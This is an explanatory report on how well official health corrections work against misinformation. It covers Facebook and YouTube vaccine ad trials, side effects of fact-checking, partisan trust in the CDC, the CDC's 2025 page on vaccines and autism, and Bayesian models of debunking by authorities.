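Ho, Breza and colleagues did count vaccinations in *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*. Doctors and nurses recorded videos of about 30 seconds for the study, some of which addressed common myths, including the one about mRNA and DNA. Facebook showed the videos as advertisements in randomly chosen areas with low vaccination rates between December 2021 and March 2022. They reached 17.8 million people in the United States and 11.5 million in France. Some versions also asked viewers to pass the message on to friends.

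People watched the videos at rates that were good by industry standards, but the videos did not detectably raise vaccination rates in either country. For the simplest American version, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 0.13 percentage points in a county's vaccination rate, over a period when the rate in the comparison counties rose by 2.34 points. The numbers in Athey and colleagues' paper imply about 0.33 extra vaccinations for every hundred people reached. The 0.13 figure covers all residents of a county, many of whom never saw the videos, so the two are not directly comparable, but they are still in some tension.

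Ho and colleagues suspect that the campaign came too late. By the winter of 2021–22 most people had made up their minds about vaccination, and France had already made daily life very difficult for the unvaccinated, so those still unvaccinated were mostly determined to stay that way. Some members of the team had run a similar campaign in late 2020, using videos that asked Americans not to travel for Thanksgiving and Christmas. That campaign reduced how far people travelled and the number of infections afterwards.

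Other trials that measured vaccination directly also found effects. Athey and colleagues cite a YouTube advertising experiment in selected American counties, with an estimated cost of about $1 per additional vaccination. In California, a text message sent one day after people learned they were eligible raised the vaccination rate by 3.57 percentage points, and a text eight days after raised it by 1.06 points. These messages reminded people of something many of them probably already meant to do, rather than refuting a falsehood.

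Official messages can change behaviour, at least when people are still undecided and the next step is easy. There is much less evidence that they do so by correcting false beliefs. An agency may get more people vaccinated by telling them where the clinic is than by correcting what they believe, and clinic locations were also what people learned best from the Facebook and Instagram advertisements.

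### Doubting true claims as well

In Brazil, the WHO's rebuttals had weakened some accurate beliefs about Zika. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same side effect in 6,127 people across the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, which were either fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation as a problem. Each type had a conventional version and one that the researchers had redesigned to try to avoid side effects. Everyone then rated three true statements and two false ones from 1 to 4.

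In the United States, the two kinds of fact-check lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 and 0.37 points, and three of the four other interventions lowered it by 0.14 to 0.27. But four of the six interventions also made people doubt the true statements more, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, both fact-checks reduced belief in the false statements, and four of the six interventions again increased doubt about the true ones, by 0.13 to 0.16. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically clear, although most were in the same direction. The Hong Kong sample was much younger, which may partly explain this.

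The redesigned fact-checks did no better than the conventional ones. One idea behind them was that a fact-check should focus on the claim and say little about the politician who made it. In the United States, only the fact-check that focused on the politician detectably raised doubt about true statements. In Poland, only the one that focused on the claim did.

Whether corrections do more good than harm depends on how much of what people see is false. The American fact-check that focused on the politician reduced belief in false statements by 0.35 points and belief in true ones by 0.11. If a point of misplaced doubt does as much harm as a point of misplaced belief, and the effects spread evenly over everything a person reads, the correction would do more harm than good when less than about 23% of the statements a person meets are false. Hoes and colleagues argue that the real share is far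 lower, since most people rarely come across misinformation. Both assumptions behind the 23% figure are crude, and a false belief about a medicine can do much more damage than a passing doubt about a news item. Still, the calculation shows why the side effect deserves attention even though it is small, and why a flood of AI-made falsehoods would make corrections more worthwhile.

People also tend to doubt news before anyone intervenes. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People could tell true news from false fairly well, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32).

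The side effect does not always appear. In the American, British and Canadian experiments on COVID-19 corrections, belief in true claims fell in one of the six rounds that included corrections, and by only 0.03 points. Those articles refuted specific claims and did not discuss misinformation in general. Researchers who re-analysed 33 experiments on advance warnings, given through videos and games, found that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious of everything. That counts against the idea that any message about falsehoods causes general doubt, though the fact-checks in Poland and the United States were fairly specific and some of them still had the side effect.

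When Hoes and colleagues retested their American participants a week later, both the added doubt about true statements and the improvement on false ones had disappeared. An agency that repeats its corrections to maintain their benefit may therefore also renew the doubt, and no one has yet measured the effect of doing this for months.

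## Trust in the CDC by party, and its 2025 page on vaccines and autism

The COVID-19 corrections in the panel experiments named no source, so readers could judge only the content. When an agency signs a correction, readers can also consider whether they trust the agency. Most Americans trusted the CDC when Vraga and Bode ran their Zika experiment in 2016. That trust has since fallen sharply among both Republicans and Democrats, though at different times.

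### Republicans lost trust first, then Democrats

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, regularly asks people how much they trust the CDC to provide reliable information. At the start of the pandemic, 85% of adults and 90% of Republicans trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025). About five months later, in a poll that ended in early September, the share of Republicans had fallen to 60%, while 74% of Democrats still trusted the agency (KFF, 2020).

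Trump was president during that decline, so Republicans were not simply reacting to the other party being in charge. Their trust in Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease official, fell by 29 points over the same months, and 86% of them trusted Trump as a source of information about the virus. Half of Republicans thought hydroxychloroquine, which Trump had promoted, was an effective treatment, compared with 8% of Democrats. Many Republicans probably sided with the president when he and the health agencies disagreed, though a poll can't confirm that.

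By September 2023 only 40% of Republicans trusted the CDC, compared with 88% of Democrats, and the gap had reached 48 percentage points.

Democrats began to lose trust after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, his health secretary. The share of Democrats who trusted the CDC on vaccines fell from 64% that September to 55% in January 2026, according to KFF (2026), which polled 1,426 adults. Trust was 43% among Republicans and 47% among all adults, the lowest overall figure since the pandemic began. Part of the long decline may come from a change in the question, since KFF asked about the coronavirus in 2020 and about vaccines later.

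Just before the January poll, the CDC announced changes that cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that this would rebuild trust. Among people who had heard about the changes, 53% said they now trusted federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement split about evenly, with 28% saying more and 27% saying less.

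Gallup has a longer series of surveys, which ask whether each of several agencies is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job (wording in Gallup, 2024), not whether people trust it. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) charts the answers since 2003. Between 60% and 66% of Americans rated the CDC excellent or good in every survey up to 2019 except the one in 2014, when 50% did. In 2021 the share was 40%, because positive ratings among Republicans had fallen from 70% to 16%. In September 2026 it was 26%, after a similar fall among Democrats.

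Distrust of federal information extends to other subjects. Majorities of Americans have little or no trust in what the government tells them about elections and politics, foreign affairs or the environment, according to PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026).

### Why the polls disagree about the parties

In KFF's January poll, Democrats trusted the CDC more than Republicans did. In another poll two months later, Republicans trusted it far more than Democrats did. *One Year In* (2026), by Harvard's T.H. Chan School of Public Health together with the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of adults who trust the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% to 50% in a year. It fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

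The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,006 adults in November 2025 and found no significant difference between the parties. The table shows these results beside Gallup's latest.

| Poll | What it measured | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, November 2025 | Confidence that the CDC gives trustworthy information on vaccine safety and effectiveness | 52% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
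| KFF, January 2026 | Trust in the CDC for reliable information about vaccines | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, March–April 2026 | Trust in the CDC's recommendations "to improve health in general" | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| Gallup, September 2026, from Adkins | Rating of the CDC's job as excellent or good | 26% | 20% | 32% |

The results differ partly because the pollsters asked about different subjects. KFF and Annenberg asked about vaccines, on which many Republicans have doubted the CDC since the pandemic. The Harvard pollsters asked about health in general, and Republicans like much of the government's current health advice. Among Republicans, 83% support the new federal dietary guidelines. Other agencies issue those guidelines, but respondents may well have had them in mind. A Republican can think the CDC is on the right track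 and still doubt its vaccine advice.

The order of the questions probably matters too. Before the Harvard pollsters asked about current trust in the CDC, they asked people to recall how much they had trusted it before Trump took office. They then told respondents that the agencies had new leaders under Trump, and asked whether this made them trust the agencies more or less. 85% of Democrats said less, and 52% of Republicans said more. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre and had no part in the poll, says in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026) that these two political questions made polarised answers to the third more likely. People who have just said they trust the agency less because of Trump's appointees will be reluctant to say a minute later that they trust it.

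Question order can't explain everything, because Republicans also rated the CDC more highly than Democrats did in Gallup's 2026 survey, which didn't include those lead-in questions. In Gallup's 2024 survey, Democrats' rating of the CDC was 46 points higher than Republicans'. A year later it was only five points higher, at 34% against 29%, according to Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025). By September 2026, Republicans' rating was 12 points higher. Gallup asked only about 600 people about the CDC that year, so the 12-point gap is only somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. People asked what kind of job an agency is doing may also be judging its leaders, and someone may think the CDC is badly led but still believe what it publishes about measles.

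The polls' different dates explain a little of the difference. Democrats' trust was falling quickly when KFF polled in January, and it may have fallen further by spring. But the dates don't explain why 43% of Republicans trusted the agency in one poll and 67% in the other. The way the pollsters sorted people by party doesn't explain it either. The Harvard team counted people who only lean towards a party as its supporters, and such people usually have milder partisan views, so this should have narrowed the gap between the parties in its poll.

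Questions about whether trust has changed are even weaker evidence. In spring 2025, 57% of Republicans told pollsters at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that they would come to trust federal health recommendations more under the new leaders. A year later, 52% said that they did. Over that year, the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC rose by only four points. Part of the discrepancy arises because people can trust an agency a little more without changing their answer, and because the 2025 poll came two months into Trump's term, when Republican trust may already have risen. But some people who say their trust has grown probably just mean that they approve of the administration.

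The polls all show that trust in the CDC has fallen a long way and now depends heavily on party, but they differ on which party trusts it more. The KFF and Annenberg questions are more relevant to an agency trying to correct a falsehood about vaccines.

### Official voices with a smaller partisan gap

In the Harvard poll, Democrats and Republicans differed less in their trust of state and local health departments than in their trust of the CDC. Overall, 70% of adults trusted their local health department's recommendations and 66% trusted their state's, down over the year from 82% and 80%. Democrats' trust was higher than Republicans' by about 11 points for local departments and 7 for state ones, while Republicans' trust in the CDC was 33 points higher than Democrats'.

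Doctors were more widely trusted than any agency. About nine in ten Republicans and nine in ten Democrats trusted them, and the figures for nurses and pharmacists were nearly as high or higher. Among Democrats, 87% trusted university scientists, compared with 69% of Republicans.

A health ministry could therefore have a local official or a doctor deliver the correction, but people who tell a pollster that they trust doctors may still ignore one in an advertisement. The doctors and nurses in the Facebook videos did not detectably raise vaccination rates.

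### Messengers from one's own party

Several experiments tested whether a politician can do better. For *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Pink, Chu and colleagues recruited 1,480 Republicans unvaccinated against COVID-19. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse vaccination, some saw prominent Democrats endorse it, and a control group saw neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the control group and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one. Those who saw the Democratic endorsement had more negative attitudes towards the vaccine than the control group and were less likely to say they would encourage others to get it.

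Those were only intentions. Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, counted vaccinations. They cut together 27 seconds of Donald Trump praising the vaccine in Fox News interviews and paid $100,000 to show the clip as a YouTube advertisement in October 2021, in 1,014 randomly chosen American counties. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 in the average county that got the advertisement, compared with counties that didn't. Over all of them that comes to about 104,000 vaccinations. (This is the YouTube campaign that Athey and colleagues cite for its low cost.)

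The estimate is weaker evidence than most researchers would want. Its one-tailed p-value was 0.097, so if the advertisement had no effect, a rise at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Comparing this result with that of the doctors' videos does not establish that Trump persuaded people whom doctors could not, because the doctors' campaign started later and the difference between an uncertain gain and no detectable gain is itself uncertain.

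Even if the advertisement worked, few health agencies can use the method. They can't count on the politician their doubters admire to say the right thing, and a minister from the governing party is the wrong messenger for people who voted against it.

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tested how support for a pandemic policy depends on who proposes it. Its 12,955 participants, in seven countries including Brazil, Italy, South Korea and the United States, evaluated policies from politicians on one side or the other, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. People supported a policy more when their own side proposed it than when the other side did, and Americans were not unusually polarised. Policies from experts and bipartisan coalitions won broader support, and people on both the left and the right liked and trusted the experts.

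The CDC used to benefit from being seen as that kind of neutral expert, but it has lost much of that advantage. In the Harvard poll, 68% of adults agreed that federal health agencies' recommendations since early 2025 have been influenced too much by leaders' personal beliefs, including 54% of Republicans, most of whom approve of what the agencies are doing. KFF found that only 38% of adults had at least some confidence in the agencies to base decisions on science and not on officials' personal views, with little difference between Democrats (44%) and Republicans (40%). In July 2025, before the CDC changed its advice on autism, majorities in both parties already doubted that the agencies based decisions on science.

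### Can a message raise trust itself?

An agency might try to repair trust before any particular falsehood appears. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested an inexpensive way to do this in *Intervening on Trust in Science to Reduce Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation*. They reasoned that people distrust scientists partly because scientific advice keeps changing, and that explaining why it changes might help.

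In January 2021 the team recruited 1,017 American adults. Half saw an infographic about shopping for butter and margarine, which explained that scientific recommendations change as new evidence arrives. The control group saw one about how hunting dogs point at their targets. Everyone had to spend at least a minute on their infographic. Before the infographic and again at the end, participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire on trust in science and scientists, scored from 1 to 5. In between they rated how believable they found seven statements about COVID-19, such as that 5G phone networks had spread it, and how likely they were to take seven precautions.

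Trust rose by 0.07 points among people who saw the butter infographic and by 0.04 in the control group, so the infographic added about 0.03 points on a scale that spans four points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but very small.

Based on their answers, about 81% of participants fell into a group that found the scientific account of the virus's origin plausible and most of the false claims incredible. Seeing the infographic did not directly change anyone's chance of being in that group by a detectable amount. Agley and colleagues found a slight indirect effect, in which the infographic raised trust and people with more trust were more likely to be in the scientific group. But participants answered the second trust questionnaire after rating the statements, which makes it hard to argue that the change in trust came first. The infographic did not change people's intentions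 to take precautions such as washing hands, wearing masks and getting vaccinated.

The researchers consider the result worthwhile because the text takes a minute to read and can reach millions at almost no cost. That would be a good argument if the gain in trust improved something else. In the same data, each extra point on the trust scale was associated with much lower odds of belonging to either of the groups that found false claims believable. But the same underlying reasons may lead people both to accept mainstream science and to report trusting scientists, in which case raising trust would do little to change belief.

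*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes a German experiment that manipulated trust much more strongly. Adults under 60 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read either real statements scientists had made during the pandemic that turned out mostly right, or statements by the same scientists that turned out wrong. In a pretest, this changed trust in science by d = 0.74. The researchers found no evidence that trust affected people's intentions to protect themselves.

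Neither experiment concerned trust in a particular agency, and trust in the CDC may work differently from trust in science. Researchers have also worked out formally how distrust of an authority can block its corrections. Still, there is little experimental evidence so far that a campaign about trust can win it back.

### The page on autism and vaccines

On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The old page said that studies had shown no link between the two. The new page says that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

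Kennedy told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, according to KFF Health News, and nobody consulted the CDC's own group on developmental disabilities. The page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the CDC kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a physician whose vote Kennedy had needed to win confirmation.

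FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg centre, reviewed the new page's arguments in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. The central argument relies on the fact that no study can prove that something never happens. A study can only show that any effect must be smaller than the study could detect, and larger studies leave room only for smaller effects. "Not ruled out" is therefore true of nearly any harm. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor, pointed out that nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism either.

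The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies of whether vaccines cause autism, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. On its new page, the CDC objects that studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine observed children rather than assigning them to vaccination at random. Researchers can't run a randomized trial now because it would mean deliberately leaving children unprotected against measles.

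The page also points to aluminium, which several infant vaccines contain in small amounts to strengthen the immune response. A Danish study of more than 1.2 million children found no association between aluminium from vaccines and autism. The CDC took its contrary evidence from two of the study's 15 supplementary figures and tables. The study's secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons, of which about 27 would be expected to reach the usual threshold of significance by chance alone.

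Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for Kennedy's department, called the rewrite a "common-sense update" that reflected the department's commitment to transparency. But the rewritten page's most important sentence misleads in the same way as the headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination, and this time the source was the agency people would normally consult to check such a claim.

### What the new wording does to readers

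Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, and his colleagues tested the rewrite on 2,989 adults in the United States. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the design in *Words matter*. One group read the CDC's old statement, one read the new one, and a control group read neither. Participants then responded on a seven-point scale to statements about vaccines, science and government.

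People who read the new wording judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get recommended vaccinations. They were also less certain that vaccines are safe than people who read the old wording, as Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reported when the study came out in *Science* on 30 April. They trusted the CDC less and were more likely to accept typical forms of science denial, such as conspiracy theories and the selective use of research, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). The effects were similar whatever people's politics.

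Republicans and Democrats apparently did not respond very differently to the statement from Kennedy's CDC. This is surprising because polls show large partisan gaps in stated trust, which suggest that Republicans would accept the statement and Democrats would reject it. People's answers to "do you trust the CDC?" may be a poor guide to how they react when they read something it has written. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT who was not part of the study, noted that most people don't follow health guidelines closely, which makes a government agency an authoritative voice for them. However, comparing an effect between parties takes many more participants than detecting it overall, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

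Readers seem to have believed the CDC while losing trust in it. They probably lost trust because the new text accuses health authorities of ignoring evidence. The CDC is itself a health authority, so anyone who accepts the accusation has grounds to distrust the agency and its older advice.

An official channel, then, can still influence people when what it publishes is misleading. It is encouraging that the public hasn't stopped listening, since an agency that nobody believed couldn't correct falsehoods. But the same influence can spread them, so "listen to the official channels" is good advice only as long as the channels are accurate. Anybody who now uses a chatbot to write an article claiming that vaccines may cause autism can cite the CDC.

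The experiment varied the wording but not the sender, so it can't separate the influence of the CDC's name from that of the text. The same text might have had as much effect on an unknown website. The team also measured intentions right after a single reading. If the effects of misleading official statements fade as quickly as those of the COVID-19 corrections did, the effect of one reading would be gone within weeks. But the page stays up, and people may see its claims many times in the news and from vaccine opponents who quote it. Böhm and colleagues argue that even a modest drop in vaccination would cause preventable illness if it were widespread and lasted.

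Many of those readers will not have made up their minds. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that in April 2025, 63% of adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, and that most people were unsure about it. People who are unsure can more easily accept that a link has "not been ruled out" than that one exists, because they can accept the first statement and remain unsure.

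### When the CDC and doctors' organisations disagree

For decades, the CDC and the main medical associations gave the same advice. After the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, declared that an abundance of evidence shows no link between the two. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the CDC to take the new claims down.

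The Annenberg survey ran from 21 to 24 November 2025, starting two days after the page changed. It asked people whose recommendation they would be more likely to accept if the AMA and the CDC gave conflicting advice on the safety of a vaccine. Among respondents, 35% chose the AMA, 16% chose the CDC, 21% would accept neither and 27% weren't sure.

Supporters of both parties preferred the AMA to the CDC, Democrats by 43% to 18% and Republicans by 31% to 13%. The main difference was that 32% of Republicans said they would reject both, compared with 8% of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, the AMA led by 50% to 13%. The CDC led only among those under 30, by 24% to 19%, a difference that could be due to chance.

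An independent professional body can apparently replace an official channel that has lost public trust, and more people in both parties would follow it. But nearly half of all adults would follow neither or didn't know, and a public disagreement between authorities may mainly lead them to stop consulting either. Two months later, 81% of adults still told KFF that the MMR vaccine was safe for children, so this had not happened on a large scale.

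The survey also suggests that few people had noticed the change. Half of the respondents weren't sure what the CDC's page said about autism, 20% correctly picked the new statement, and 19% thought the old one was still there. The old heading, which remained on the page with an asterisk, may have confused some of those who had looked. When asked which statement came closer to their own view, 52% of respondents chose the old one and 30% the new one. Among Democrats, 74% chose the old one, compared with 33% of Republicans.

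We can't tell from those answers what effect the page had, because opinion had already been moving in its direction for years. In April 2021, 71% of Americans told Annenberg that the claim that increased vaccination is to blame for the number of children with autism was false, and 10% thought it was true. By October 2023, before Kennedy took office, those shares were 65% and 16%.

By March 2026, around three quarters of Americans or more trusted the AMA, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Heart Association, and about six in ten trusted the CDC, according to an Annenberg poll that Grabenstein cites. Jamieson thinks people used to follow both the CDC and the associations without having to choose, and that now, when they have to, more of them choose the associations. An experiment could test whether a statement from the AMA would undo the effect of reading the CDC's new page,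 but Böhm and colleagues did not test this in theirs.

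## A model of what people infer when an authority calls a claim false

People who read the CDC's rewritten page moved towards its claim about vaccines and autism, and they also came to trust the CDC less. These reactions are compatible because an agency's statement is evidence about the agency as well as the claim. Readers' conclusions about each depend on what they already thought of both.

*How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization* (Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe, 2024) turns this idea into a mathematical model. Its main example is the claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, which many Republicans still believed after officials of both parties had rejected it. In the model, two groups can stay that divided even when both see the same statements and reason correctly from what they already believe.

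### One statement, two observers

This simplified version of the model uses made-up numbers, not the paper's. Suppose an agency is either honest or partisan. An honest agency debunks 90% of false claims and, by mistake, 10% of true ones. A partisan agency dislikes the side that makes the claims, and debunks 90% of the false ones and 80% of the true ones. Two observers each think the agency is equally likely to be either type. One, the believer, thinks a certain claim is 80% likely to be true. The other, the sceptic, thinks it is 20% likely.

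The agency then debunks the claim. The chance of this was 90% if the claim is false, whichever type the agency is, and 45% if the claim is true, the average of 10% and 80%. The debunking was therefore twice as likely if the claim is false, so by Bayes' rule it halves the odds that the claim is true. The believer's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%, and the sceptic's fall from 1:4 to 1:8, or 11%.

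The believer still thinks the claim is probably true, and a partisan agency is eight times as likely as an honest one to debunk a true claim, so the believer's estimated probability that the agency is honest falls from 50% to 24%. The sceptic thinks the claim is probably false, and both types of agency debunk false claims equally often, so the sceptic's estimate falls only to 46%.

The observers are now 56 points apart on the claim, barely less than the 60 they started with, and they also disagree about the agency. If the agency then debunks a claim on another subject that both think 50% likely, the believer ends up at 41% and the sceptic at 35%.

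The effect of a debunking depends heavily on initial trust in the agency. A believer who was 90% sure that the agency was honest would have dropped from 80% to 43% confidence in the claim after the first debunking. One who was 10% sure would have dropped only to 76%.

### The full model

Radkani and colleagues replace the two types with a continuous range of motives. Observers imagine an authority that weighs up whether to debunk a claim or do nothing, and they assume it assigns each action a value, or utility:

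U_total(a) = α_target × U_target(a) + α_accuracy × U_accuracy(a)

- a is the action, either debunking or doing nothing.
- U_target is what the action does to the side that makes the claim: −1 for debunking, which harms that side, and 0 for doing nothing.
- α_target is the authority's bias, from −0.5 (against that side) to 0.5 (in its favour). An authority with a negative value gains from the harm.
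- U_accuracy is how well the action fits the truth. It is highest for debunking a claim that is certainly false, or leaving alone one that is certainly true.
- α_accuracy is how much the authority cares about that fit, from 0 to 1.

If L is the probability that the claim is true, U_accuracy works out at −L for debunking and −(1 − L) for doing nothing. Debunking is then worth more to the authority than doing nothing by

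D = α_accuracy × (1 − 2L) − α_target

An authority usually takes the option it values more, but not always. Under the softmax choice rule, the probability of action a is proportional to e^(β × U_total(a)), where β sets how consistently the authority picks the option it values more. With two options, the probability of debunking is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D)), where D is the total utility of debunking minus that of the other option. The simulations set β at 10.

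An observer might have two authorities in mind. One cares about accuracy and has no bias (α_accuracy = 0.8, α_target = 0). The other cares little about accuracy and is biased against the claim's side (α_accuracy = 0.2, α_target = −0.3). If the claim is 80% likely to be true, the first would debunk it less than 1% of the time and the second about 86%. If it is 20% likely to be true, both would debunk it about 99% of the time. A believer who sees a debunking therefore has strong evidence that the authority is the biased one, while a sceptic learns almost nothing about which one it is.

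Observers then reason backwards from the action to its causes:

P(L, α | a) ∝ P(a | L, α) × P(L, α)

The right-hand term is what an observer believed beforehand about the claim and the authority's two motives (α stands for both). The middle term is how likely the authority was to act as it did if those beliefs were right. Multiplying them gives the new beliefs, up to a scaling factor (∝ means "is proportional to"). Each belief has an average and a spread, and a wide spread means the observer is unsure.

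### What happened in the simulations

Each simulation had two groups. Believers thought claims from one side of a dispute were 80% likely to be true on average, and sceptics thought 20%. Both groups started with the same view of the authority, then watched it debunk five claims from that side, carrying their updated beliefs from each debunking to the next.

The researchers varied how sure the groups were about the dispute, how accurate and how biased they thought the authority was, and how sure they were of each of those two judgements. Three levels of each of these five factors gave 243 pairs of groups.

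The groups' beliefs about the dispute converged in only a minority of the pairs. In most, the groups stayed apart, and in some of those they also came to disagree about the authority. In a few pairs the gap grew, because both groups believed the claims less but the sceptics' belief fell further. These proportions describe only the pairs that the researchers chose to simulate. The paper does not estimate how common each pair is in real societies, so the model can't be used to predict how often an agency's corrections will fail.

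In the simulations, debunking worked best when people were unsure about the dispute, thought the authority cared strongly about accuracy, and thought it impartial or biased in favour of the claim's side. For example, two groups who were unsure of their opinions, but confident that the authority was accurate and impartial, both ended up thinking the claims more likely false than true. When the groups were sure of their opinions but unsure about the authority, neither changed its mind. Instead, the believers came to see the authority as highly biased and uninterested in accuracy, while the sceptics came to think it cared a lot about accuracy.

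A messenger from the believers' own side has an advantage because they can't attribute its debunking to bias. MIT's *Model reveals why debunking election misinformation often doesn't work* (2024) gives the example of Fox News declaring that Joe Biden had won Arizona. But this only works if believers are sure whose side the messenger is on. In the model, those who only suspected that the authority favoured them quickly decided that it was against them, and their opinions hardly changed. Republicans had little doubt about Trump's loyalties when he praised the COVID-19 vaccine, but they might well have doubted those of a little-known Republican official.

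Lost trust also affected later debunkings. The researchers carried each pair of groups' final views of the authority into a new, related dispute, on which both groups started at 50% and were very unsure. After five more debunkings, the groups differed on the new subject by 0 to 30 percentage points, with a median of about 8, a modest gap for groups that had started in agreement. The effect also requires the subjects to be close enough for a suspicion of bias to carry over, although MIT describes the new topics as unrelated. In a few cases, the authority won back some of the believers' trust during the second dispute.

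An authority's silence can also affect what people believe. In one extra run, the authority debunked one claim and ignored four others, and the groups converged on the view it had debunked. Observers who expect an authority to correct falsehoods take its silence as a sign that a claim is true. An agency can't answer hundreds of AI-made claims, so its silence could make the unanswered ones more believable. But the effect is probably weaker outside the model, because most people never notice which rumours an agency has ignored, and those who do may realise that it has limited staff.

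### When two sources contradict each other

An official statement often reaches people alongside a message that says the opposite. Henderson and Gebharter studied that case with a simpler model in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. Each source is either reliable, meaning it is always right, or unreliable, meaning it reports at random.

In this model, a single report provably can't push two people's beliefs about a claim in opposite directions, whatever they thought beforehand. It can push their trust in the source in opposite directions, because someone who expected the report will trust the source more and someone who found it implausible will trust the source less.

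Two conflicting reports can drive people's beliefs apart if they trust different sources. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is 75% sure of a claim and Bob is 25% sure. Alice gives the first source a 60% chance of being reliable and the second 40%, while Bob gives the first 40% and the second 60%. An unreliable source supports the claim 40% of the time. When the first source supports the claim and the second denies it, Alice's belief rises to 87% and Bob's falls to 20%. If Alice had trusted each source as much as Bob did, their beliefs would have moved in the same direction, however much they disagreed at first.

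This is a reason to worry about open disagreement between the CDC and the doctors' organisations, since people who trust one and people who trust the other can move further apart after hearing both. Similarly, a person who trusts an AI-written article more than the agency correcting it can end up more convinced of the falsehood than before reading either. But with one report on each side, two people's beliefs move in opposite directions, away from each other, for at most a quarter of the possible combinations of trust.

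### Can it be rational to resist a correction?

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argued that refusing to change one's mind need not be a sign of bias, although psychologists have often treated it as one. In their example, two doctors see the same cholesterol result, and each becomes more confident in a different diagnosis. Both can be reasoning correctly if they disagree about the patient's blood sugar, which changes what the result means. An authority's motive similarly changes what its denial means, because a denial is weak evidence against a claim if the agency would have issued it whether or not the claim was true.

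People seem to make allowance for doubtful information. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in how informative their signals were.

"Rational" in this argument describes only the step from old beliefs to new ones. Someone whom a fabricated video has made 80% sure that an election was stolen may update that belief perfectly and still be badly wrong. Their suspicion of the agency may also lack a good basis. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports two experiments in which 735 people judged political headlines and then saw fact-checks of them. They updated their beliefs about the headlines in a nearly Bayesian way, but their trust in the news sources was harder to shift, and partisan cues distorted it.

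The model may also explain too much. For almost any reaction to a correction, a researcher can find starting beliefs that would make it reasonable. The explanation is convincing only if somebody measures those beliefs first and then uses them to predict the reaction.

When people resist a correction because they doubt the agency's motives, the agency would do better to find a messenger they trust, or give evidence they can check, than to repeat itself. A more trusted messenger may not help much if people resist because they don't want the claim to be false.

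### How well the model fits real people

Radkani and colleagues did not test the debunking model on people, which they call its most significant limitation. The closest test is of the punishment model it came from. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) asked Americans to read stories about invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and may punish them. The researchers measured beliefs before and after. In the first experiment, with 358 people, the model's predictions for stories it had not been fitted to had a correlation of 0.93 with changes in people's beliefs about how wrong the act was, and 0.96 with changes in their beliefs about the authority's bias.

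A later experiment tested whether seeing the same events brings people together. Participants watched the authority punish four people for daxing. Those who had read that daxing was harmful ended up agreeing with those who knew only that the authority was just. But those who had read that daxing was harmful and those who had read that it was harmless were still 2 points apart on a seven-point scale, and had also come to differ by about 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice. The debunking model predicts this pattern for a divided society. However, each group had only 50 to 60 people, the participants had no stake in daxing, and punishing someone is not the same as correcting a claim.

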